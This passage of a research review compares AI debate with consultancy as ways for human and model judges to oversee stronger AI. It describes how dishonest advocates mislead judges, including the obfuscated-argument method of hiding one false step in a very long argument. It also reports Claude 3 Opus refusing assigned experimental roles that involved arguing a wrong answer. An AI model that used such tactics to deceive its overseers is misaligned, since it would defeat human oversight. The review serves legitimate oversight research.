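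The researchers have made their data available, so it should be possible to remove the effect of selection by comparing the two protocols using only the 51 judges who took part in both. This would not remove the effect of practice, which is harder to allow for because every judge saw the protocols in the same order.

The first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used human judges only for COVID-19 claims and only language models to judge climate claims. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adds human judges for climate claims and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lower figure presumably comes from climate change. The final abstract also states that the 15.2-point figure applies only to COVID-19.

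### One session each on unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten questions on each. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific, all with English as their first language. They kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and randomly dropping some responses to balance the numbers of correct and false beliefs.

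Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. The participant then answered a narrower question, in this case whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has built reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to choose the second answer, which is wrong. Across the human experiments, the general belief and the narrower answer matched about two-thirds of the time.

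Participants answered a question and rated their confidence, then saw a debate or took part in a consultancy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the advocate and had three turns of at most 100 words. The side defending the false answer had to argue consistently from the false general belief, so in the supersonic example it had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable aircraft. Participants then answered the question again. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could improve with practice or carry information from one debate into another.

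| General belief | Protocol | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Correct | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| False | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| All | Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

Beliefs affected accuracy much more here than in the COVID-19 study. Judges with a false general belief improved by 24 points after a debate but were still wrong more often than not. Final accuracy was higher under debate than under consultancy, by 10 points for these judges and by 12 points for judges with a correct belief. The groups are small, so neither gap is reliable by itself, but the results don't suggest that debate beats consultancy only for people who start with a correct belief.

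### Two tests with different answers

Carro and colleagues compared each group's answers before and after the session and concluded that only debate improved human accuracy. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 23 changed their answer, 19 to the correct one and 4 to the wrong one. This improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). In consultancy, 34 of the 80 judges changed their answer, 16 to the correct one and 18 to the wrong one.

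These tests show whether people's answers improved after each protocol. They don't show which protocol leaves people more accurate, because one change can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. Carro and colleagues report a direct test of final accuracy for two versions of debate, but not for debate against consultancy with human judges. The published figures are enough to calculate it:

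gap = 53/92 − 39/80 = 57.6% − 48.75% = 8.9 points

standard error = √(0.576 × 0.424 / 92 + 0.4875 × 0.5125 / 80) = 7.6 points

The gap between debate and consultancy in the final scores is only about 1.2 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.25). The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 points in debate's, so these scores can't establish that debate did better.

The test of change is more sensitive because it compares each person with themselves, which removes much of the variation between people. But it does not control for the effect of thinking about a question a second time. In the second of the 2022 experiments, accuracy rose slightly on the second judgment even for people who had seen no arguments. Comparing debate with consultancy helps to rule out such effects.

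Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 points with consultancy. A rough test of this 18.8-point difference gives p ≈ 0.03 before correcting for multiple tests. But more than half of the difference comes from the debate group having started 10 points lower, a gap that debate can't have caused because neither group had seen any arguments yet. A group that starts unusually low partly by chance also tends to do better when asked again.

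The headline result excludes two further groups of judges, of 127 and 105 people, who read the same kind of debate and answered on their own before discussing it with others. Combining all three groups gives the following results.

| Group | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later discussed it with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
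| Later discussed it with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The combined improvement is about 10 points. This is smaller than the headline figure but much better supported, because 58 people switched to the correct answer and 25 to the wrong one. Debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy is also about 10 points (p ≈ 0.11), or about 13 points if we compare changes in accuracy instead (p ≈ 0.10). Debate is probably better than consultancy here, but 80 consultancy judges are too few to be confident of this. A study would need about 490 judges for each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of nine points in final accuracy.

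Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could use what they learned from a debate to answer a related question. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flights, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this condition were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as people who answered the debated question. This accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. Carro and colleagues nonetheless take the similar results as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions.

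### Confidence without accuracy

In both studies, judges changed their minds more often in consultancy than in debate, but to less effect. In the COVID-19 study, judges switched their answer in 35–38% of consultancies and 24–28% of debates, depending on their beliefs. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 43% and 25%. One likely reason is that debate judges hear an objection to each side's case before deciding whether to switch.

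Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with a consultant and from 58 to 68 with a debate. The COVID-19 researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges who had talked to a consultant would have scored better on average by always saying 50%.

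Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate. Carro and colleagues combined the people who had only read a debate with those who later discussed it with others. This group was right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. A supervisor could accept these high-confidence answers and check the rest, but they made up only 28% of the total, and a quarter of them were wrong.

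### Votes and discussions

With accuracy this low, a single member of the public would be a poor supervisor, so Carro and colleagues examined whether several would do better. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted each group's majority answer, without running a separate voting experiment. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges had more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements were significant (p = .028).

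Improvements of 19 points make voting look much more effective than a single judge, but this is mostly a consequence of how majorities work. If each of three judges is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is near 50%, the accuracy of a majority vote rises about 1.5 times as fast as p. Individual members of these groups improved by 13 points, so a majority vote should improve by about 19.5 points, which is almost exactly what happened. Voting amplified what people had learned from the debate, but there is no sign it added anything else. Voting also helps less at this level of accuracy than it helped Khan and colleagues' annotators, who were much more accurate individually.

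A majority vote can also preserve a mistake that most members share. In half of the groups, most members had started with a false general belief, and these groups were right 42% of the time after a debate, compared with 83% for the others. Weighting votes by confidence changed the overall result by two groups out of 72, too few to show that it is better than a simple majority. Carro and colleagues did not form voting groups from the consultancy judges, so the experiment can't show whether debate would still do better than consultancy when several people vote.

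Discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked online for 3 to 10 minutes, while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person talked to two language models that argued for opposite answers, without being told who or what they were talking to. Human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, well within the range of chance, and confidence again rose by five points. Talking about their answers seems to have made people surer of them.

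### Lower accuracy than on story questions

Members of the public were much less accurate in these two studies than judges of story questions had been. The last column of the table below shows the odds of a correct answer under debate divided by the odds under consultancy.

| Judges | Questions | Debate | Consultancy | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues' annotators | Stories | 88% | 78% | +10 points | 2.1 |
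| New York University participants, with human advocates | Stories | 84% | 74% | +10 points | 1.8 |
| Mainstream and skeptical Prolific judges | COVID-19 | 70% | 60% | +10 points | 1.6 |
| Carro and colleagues' participants | Technology | 58% | 49% | +9 points | 1.4 |

Debate's lead is about 10 points in every row, even though accuracy under debate falls by 30 points from the first row to the last. One would expect this if changing the judges and the task affected overall accuracy but not debate's lead. But the data are too imprecise to show that the lead is constant, since the true lead in the last row could be anywhere from −6 to +24 points. In terms of odds, debate's advantage is smaller where the judges are less accurate, though the margins of error are also wide.

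The annotators had far more practice at judging than Carro and colleagues' participants, but they also had better evidence, so the 30-point gap can't all be attributed to judging ability. The annotators could rely on verified quotations, whereas members of the public had no way to check an advocate's facts. A judge of the supersonic question might read one debater describing Concorde's passenger service and the other insisting that no such aircraft had ever worked reliably. Without some outside knowledge, the judge would struggle to tell which debater was making things up.

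The judges' accuracy before seeing any arguments also differed. The annotators scored 60% on story questions, while Carro and colleagues' main debate group scored 41%, because many of its members held false beliefs that led them to the wrong answer. Those with a false belief ended at only 44%, but this was more than double their starting accuracy.

It is also unclear how high the scores could have been. The ceiling for story questions is roughly 90%, but neither study of the public measured how accurate its judges would have been with time to consult reliable sources. No outside expert checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote, so some of the official answers may be open to dispute. Neither study tested its judges on story questions too, so they can't be compared with the annotators on the same task.

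## Lay judges and experts on technical questions

Judges of story questions lacked only the text, but a judge who can't program may see all the code and still not understand it. Michael and colleagues warn that their results on stories may not carry over to cases where the judge lacks a skill. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment also lacked technical knowledge, but many held false beliefs about the topics too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of missing knowledge.

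### Coding questions for people who could not program

After the story experiments, a team at New York University tried debate on computer code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots. For each question, the judge saw a Python function, an input and two possible outputs, one correct and one made up by GPT-4. Language models were the advocates in both debate and consultancy, and judges could question them and use a search engine.

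The team hired five judges through Pareto, none of whom had programming experience. They had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments, which involved a very different task. In each pilot, every judge judged two debates and two consultancies.

| Pilot | Questions | Advocate | Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Easier | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
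| Second | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Across both pilots, judges were right in 80% of debates and 95% of consultancies, whereas debate had the higher accuracy on story questions. With so few judgments, a difference this large would turn up about one time in three even if the protocols were equally good. Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates also involved the same function. It looks like a standard routine for writing a number in another base, which would turn 8 into 22 in base 3. But it subtracts where that routine would divide, so it returns 222. Anyone who assumed it was the standard routine without working through it would have chosen the wrong output.

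The team included consultancy partly as a check on the experiment. If the models could exploit the judges' ignorance, dishonest consultants should often have fooled them, but none did. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.6% with honest consultants, 87.5% with dishonest ones and 70% overall. These averages imply that eight of the ten consultants were honest, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would have been right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives five dishonest consultants in the first pilot, for a total of seven. Across both pilots, the judges' only mistake in consultancy was to disbelieve an honest consultant.

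The models were bad at defending wrong answers. One consultant claimed that a function that counted sentences beginning with "I" would find one in "Hello world" because of the function's "abstract" logic. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions included any hint of misleading someone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the honest side also made more mistakes on them. The team also gave each model a record of how the variables changed as the code ran, altered where necessary to fit the wrong answer. Even so, one consultant insisted that 14 was less than 5, a claim that a judge can reject without knowing Python.

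The gap in skill was also smaller than intended on some of the easier questions. One judge reported working through a computation. On another question, a judge could have ruled out the wrong answer by its format, because it was the only option in square brackets and the function returned its result in round ones. The pilots did not measure how often these judges would have been right without an advocate.

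Judges rarely used the search engine, averaging at most about two searches per session. Some looked up the name of a variable, which is only a label that the programmer chose. A dishonest advocate could in principle invent a consistent but false set of rules for Python, and a judge who looked nothing up would have no way to notice. A reader of the postmortem suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for. Someone could learn to do this without learning to program.

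The team dropped the project in this form, but the postmortem's author does not regard it as a negative result for debate, because the experiment lacked persuasive liars. This is reasonable, since GPT-4 had also been an unconvincing dishonest consultant in the 2023 story experiment, where debate had no lead either. The pilots are weak evidence about debate, but they show that experienced judges from a pool that had favoured debate on stories may not favour it when the task and the advocates change.

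### Advice that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people through Prolific and asked them each four questions, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The judges knew little about these subjects and were right 55% of the time on their own. They then questioned a language model whose own answer was wrong on exactly one of the four questions, so the experiment did not need a model that lies well on request. Half of the judges first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

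Judges who read both arguments had a final accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for judges without arguments. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. The arguments made judges defer less to the model. On average, judges who read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while judges without arguments multiplied those odds by about five. In an exploratory analysis, judges with arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong.

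These figures suggest that opposing arguments can help lay judges catch an expert's honest mistakes, which is useful if the expert is often wrong. When the expert is usually right, the extra doubt can cause as many errors as it prevents. The figures do not measure a debate-consultancy gap, because the model was not assigned a wrong answer half the time and both groups could question it.

### Physics arguments too long to check

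The earliest of these attempts used people as advocates. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 that settled on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that amount. Judges could read the whole question, but they found the concepts unfamiliar and confusing.

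While still trying out different kinds of question, the team planned to have Mechanical Turk workers judge debates. It would have compared their accuracy with that of people who saw no arguments and people who read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. Reading a single explanation is close to a consultancy without questions, so the study could have provided an early measure of the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy. The team abandoned the plan, partly because the workers rushed. It then found that debates were still unreliable "even with very smart and motivated judges who spent ~an hour".

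That is evidence against blaming careless judges for debate's failures, although the team published no accuracy figures for the better judges. The team set a target of more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes and began to change the rules.

One problem was that debaters could exploit ambiguous terms. A debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over the side. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. Its displacement increases only in the first sense, and that increase doesn't make the water spill. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. Because the copy answers without access to the later arguments, it can't choose a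 meaning to suit them. Human debaters can only approximate this, for instance by replaying part of the debate.

By 2020 the researchers were also choosing judges more carefully. Workers from Positly, a recruitment website, had given poor judgments, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that later judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected for people who could reason well but did not know much physics.

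Better rules and better judges still left what the researchers call the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. Suppose the debater wants to prove a false claim, F. The debater picks a related statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and then argues two things:

1. A is true.
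2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater defends each step in the same way, with another uncertain statement, which gives four steps and then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and only one is wrong. An opponent who challenges a step at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the wrong one.

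Honest arguments can be long, so judges can't reject an argument for its length. One honest physics argument had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. The debaters assigned probabilities of about 100% and 96% to the most disputed of its final steps. Such small differences decide the outcome. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being sound, but at 96% per step the chance is only 29%. Barnes and Christiano note that judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side, which they think is probably too much to ask.

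Patience and attention don't help much here, since almost every step the judge checks will be correct. This isn't a reason to prefer consultancy, because a dishonest consultant could use the same kind of argument, and nobody would tell the judge that it must contain a mistake.

### Experts in the judge's seat

No study published by late 2026 appears to have compared debate with consultancy using domain experts as judges, such as programmers judging code or doctors judging medical questions. No study appears to have given experts and lay people the same transcripts to judge, either. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether the team had shown its physics transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the mistakes. The team replied that it had not done so systematically but would be excited to see such experiments.

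The nearest substitute is a study that compared more and less experienced members of the general public. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people from Prolific each judge one AI debate about a detective story. Judges who reported more experience of debating, judging debates or solving mysteries were no more accurate. But this experience was self-reported and was not professional expertise, and the study did not include consultancy.

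There are good reasons to expect experts to gain more from debate than lay judges. An expert can check larger steps in an argument, so the debaters need fewer steps to reach a claim the judge can assess. An expert may also accept reasons that a lay judge can't evaluate. One of the physics researchers gave the example of a debater who has solved many similar problems and feels that the opponent's approach will get messy. That feeling is hard to justify to someone who has never solved such a problem, but another physicist might share it. Experts might also be less impressed by needless jargon, one of four rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues added to their debates. Together, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, though the effect of jargon alone was not statistically significant.

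An expert can catch a dishonest consultant without help. How much a judge gains from hearing an opponent depends on how much better the judge is at recognizing a mistake once it is pointed out than at finding it alone. A lay judge may be poor at both and gain little. On a hard question, an expert may be unlikely to find a mistake but recognize it immediately when an opponent points it out, and would gain a lot. On a familiar question, the expert finds the mistake alone or already knows the answer, and gains little.

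Familiar questions therefore create a ceiling problem. Suppose a judge already knows the answer to a share k of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest, the judge's accuracy is d under debate and c under consultancy. Then

debate-consultancy gap = [k + (1 − k)d] − [k + (1 − k)c] = (1 − k)(d − c)

The gap shrinks as k grows, even though debate helps just as much on the questions the judge doesn't know. The figures below are invented and assume that d is 80% and c is 70%. The last column gives the number of judgments a study would need under each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

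| Answers already known | Debate | Consultancy | Gap | Judgments needed per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | +10 points | 290 |
| Half | 90% | 85% | +5 points | 680 |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 97% | +1 point | 3,800 |

Debate prevents a third of the mistakes made under consultancy in every row. But a study of the experts in the last row would probably find no significant difference between debate and consultancy, so someone could wrongly conclude that debate doesn't help experts.

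Judges' knowledge can also make a protocol look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant answered difficult questions better than either the people or the assistant alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Part of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the assistant when they didn't. Experts judging a debate could likewise reject a long false argument because they know its conclusion is wrong, even if neither side helped them find the mistake.

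To avoid the ceiling, researchers would need questions that experts often get wrong on their own but advocates can answer reliably. Barnes and colleagues set the same requirement for their lay judges, and physics puzzles met it. With expert judges, the advocates would have to know more than the experts. The code pilots didn't meet the requirement even with judges who couldn't program, because the honest model began making mistakes as the questions got harder.

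## Language models in place of human judges

Human judges, especially experts, are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use a weaker language model judging a stronger one as a stand-in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used about five million calls to language models, far more judgments than anyone could collect from people.

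How useful such experiments are depends on whether accuracy, the debate-consultancy gap or only the protocol ranking carries over to people.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and cut each question's answer options to two. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the advocate. Four models served as judges: Gemma 7B, the weakest; GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were about equally strong; and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All four are now several generations old.

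The tasks were of three types:

- In three extractive tasks, including QuALITY, the advocates could quote from a text that the judge could not see.
- In five closed tasks, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. The questions covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, general knowledge and graduate-level science.
- One task had college-level questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

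Debate beat consultancy on all three types of question. The evidence is weakest for the image questions. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy significantly worse on these in their main text, but they say in an appendix that the p-value for its difference from debate was not low.

The comparison with direct answering, in which the judge answers without any advocate, depended much more on the task and the judge.

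| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). On questions with a hidden text, every judge did best by reading the text itself.

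Debate's advantage over direct answering mostly disappears when the judge has the same information as the advocates. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because they considered Gemma too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro only as capable as the advocates it was judging. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all, and a p-value of 0.037 is not strong evidence with this many comparisons.

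Human judges might have done better than the language models. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models get little training in judging debates because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. They also examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. In the 12 debates about misconceptions, half of the mistakes came from ambiguous questions. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments more often went wrong because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. The tasks differ, but a judge that ignores a correct rebuttal will make debate look less useful than it could be to a careful person.

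Model judges generally seem to benefit little from rebuttals. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, cutting the exchange from three rounds to one made no significant difference. The double-consultancy results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also suggest this. The model judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when the researchers combined its separate assessments of two opposing consultants, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judge could not use them.

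### When the consultant chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. They compared this with "open debate", in which one debater defends its own choice and the other has to oppose it.

Debate lost its lead over consultancy when both were open, even though the judges were the same. On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

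Judges tend to believe a consultant, which works well when the consultant is usually right. Debate was still much better than consultancy at exposing an advocate that had chosen the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues consider exposing wrong answers more important for training, because a judge that approves a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

The same reversal would probably occur with people. In the COVID-19 experiment, human judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If the consultant is right with probability r, their accuracy is

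0.84r + 0.37(1 − r)

Human judges were 70% accurate under debate. They would be equally accurate under consultancy if the consultant were right 70% of the time, and 78% accurate if it were right 88% of the time. These estimates assume that people would trust a usually reliable consultant no more than they trusted the one in the experiment, and that the questions it got wrong would be no harder than the rest.

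### Reward labels from weak judges

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model gives the ratings that people give in RLHF. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic would make these ratings more accurate. Their baseline was also a form of open consultancy, because the proposer defended its own solution, but debate did better in their experiment than in Kenton and colleagues' open protocols.

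One likely reason is that the critic could agree with the proposer. In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, the chosen answer was usually correct, but the opponent always had to attack it. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation is untested.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

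and macro-F1 is the average of the two. It penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, for a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

The table gives debate's lead on a scale of 0 to 100. The code tasks were competitive programming problems, and the logic tasks were visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Debate's lead |
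|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 |

When the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, the first lead fell by half, to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge then did better without a critic.

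A judge's ability to solve the problems does not predict whether debate helps. The two judges with the lowest solve rates gained as much as any. The benefit depended on how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate did not help, this advantage was slightly negative in one and 0.7 points in the other.

Where debate helped, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's own score. The judge had in effect relied on the critic's ability, so the critic's verdicts alone would have been about as accurate. A judge is still useful if the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment did not test dishonest critics.

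Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. With a critic, the three judges that benefited approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. This improvement is the more useful one for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning. But no people judged these debates, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether the same critics would help a human judge.

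### People and models reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues had people and eight language models judge debates from the same set, argued by Claude Opus 4.5. The p-values in the table, corrected for multiple tests, are for the change in each judge's accuracy.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
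| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The models' accuracy started high because they had probably seen the facts in training. One question was whether the Frontier supercomputer, in 2022, was the first public machine to perform a billion billion calculations per second. Few people would know this, but many web pages report it. Although these judges were weaker than the debater on general benchmarks, they already knew most of the answers.

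A judge that answers most questions correctly before a debate has little room to improve and more correct answers that it could be persuaded to give up. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could have gained only seven points. The published percentages are enough to calculate how often each judge abandoned a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

| Judge | Protocol | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
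|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| People | Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

People and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at almost the same rate in debates. If people had started with 85% of their answers right and then switched at the rates in the table, debate would have lowered their accuracy too, to about 81%. This is only an illustration, because people who knew that much would presumably switch less often. But it suggests that much of the difference between people, who improved, and Claude Sonnet 4, which got worse, comes from their starting accuracy. A high starting accuracy does not always lead to a loss, though, since GPT-5.2 also started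 high and did not get worse.

In consultancy, human judges were about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one. Claude was much less likely to give up either, as one would expect of a judge with its own knowledge of the subject.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that Carro and colleagues tested with consultancy. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy (p = .041), which left debate 2.4 points ahead. They conclude that debate did not outperform consultancy for this judge, in contrast to earlier studies. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 95% confidence interval for debate's lead runs from about −6 to 11 points. That range includes the 9-point lead they found with human judges, which was not statistically significant either. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither establishes which method leads to more accurate judgments on these questions.

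The small models also tended to favor whichever argument came first. Each debate appeared in two versions, one with the correct side's argument first and one with it second. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma was right 68% and 27% of the time.

Claude showed no such preference when Carro and colleagues tested it with an assigned belief. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges often favoured one position, more strongly in debate than in other protocols. This bias would probably make debate's lead over consultancy look smaller than it is, because consultancy has no opposing argument to put first.

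### Giving a model someone else's beliefs

Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic, to bring their starting accuracy closer to people's. Averaged over the two instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 started at about 52% accuracy, and debate and consultancy were again close to a tie, at 50.8% and 48.0%.

Judges differed in ways the averages don't show. After a debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people with a false general belief, but fell from 13% to 8% for Claude when it was told to hold the false belief. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2 also became less accurate (17% to 6%), while GPT-4o improved from 18% to 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%. With a consultant, Claude's accuracy moved towards 50%, rising from 11% to 21% with the false belief and falling from 92% to 75% with the true one.

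A model told to hold a false belief may still know the right answer and only be playing a role. Models were also told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, and they may have resolved that conflict in different ways. Their confidence was also misleading, since Claude was more confident in answers that matched the assigned belief, whether or not they were correct.

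*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* imitated human judges in more detail. The researchers gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and survey answers of real participants and had it judge the same COVID-19 claims as those people.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
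| Qwen2.5 7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Debate beat consultancy with all five judges. The personas were right eight points more often than the people they imitate. The researchers present this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI, which may be true, but the gap also means the personas are not good imitations of those people.

Giving GPT-4o a persona made it more accurate in debates but did not make its verdicts more like those of the matching person. Without a persona, it gave the same verdict as the human judge after 67.9% of debates. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 69.8% would agree 58% of the time if they made their mistakes independently, so GPT-4o without a persona shared some of people's errors. With a persona, the agreement expected from independent mistakes rises to about 61%, but actual agreement fell slightly,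 to 66.1%.

In consultancy, giving the model personas raised its agreement with human judges from 52.2% to 64.7%. It would help to know how often two people with similar beliefs agree after the same session, since a model imitating a person can't be expected to agree with that person more often than that.

### When a model can stand in for a person

Three sets of questions have now had both human and model judges under both protocols.

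| Questions | Human accuracy in debate | Human gap | Model judge | Model accuracy in debate | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 88% | +10 points | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | +22 points |
| COVID-19 | 70% | +10 points | Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | +19 points |
| Technology | 58% | +9 points | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | +2 points |

Model judges are a poor guide to how accurate people would be, since they can do either better or worse. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 12 points below the human judges' on stories, where neither knew the answers. Claude's was 21 points above the human judges' on technology, where it already knew most of the answers.

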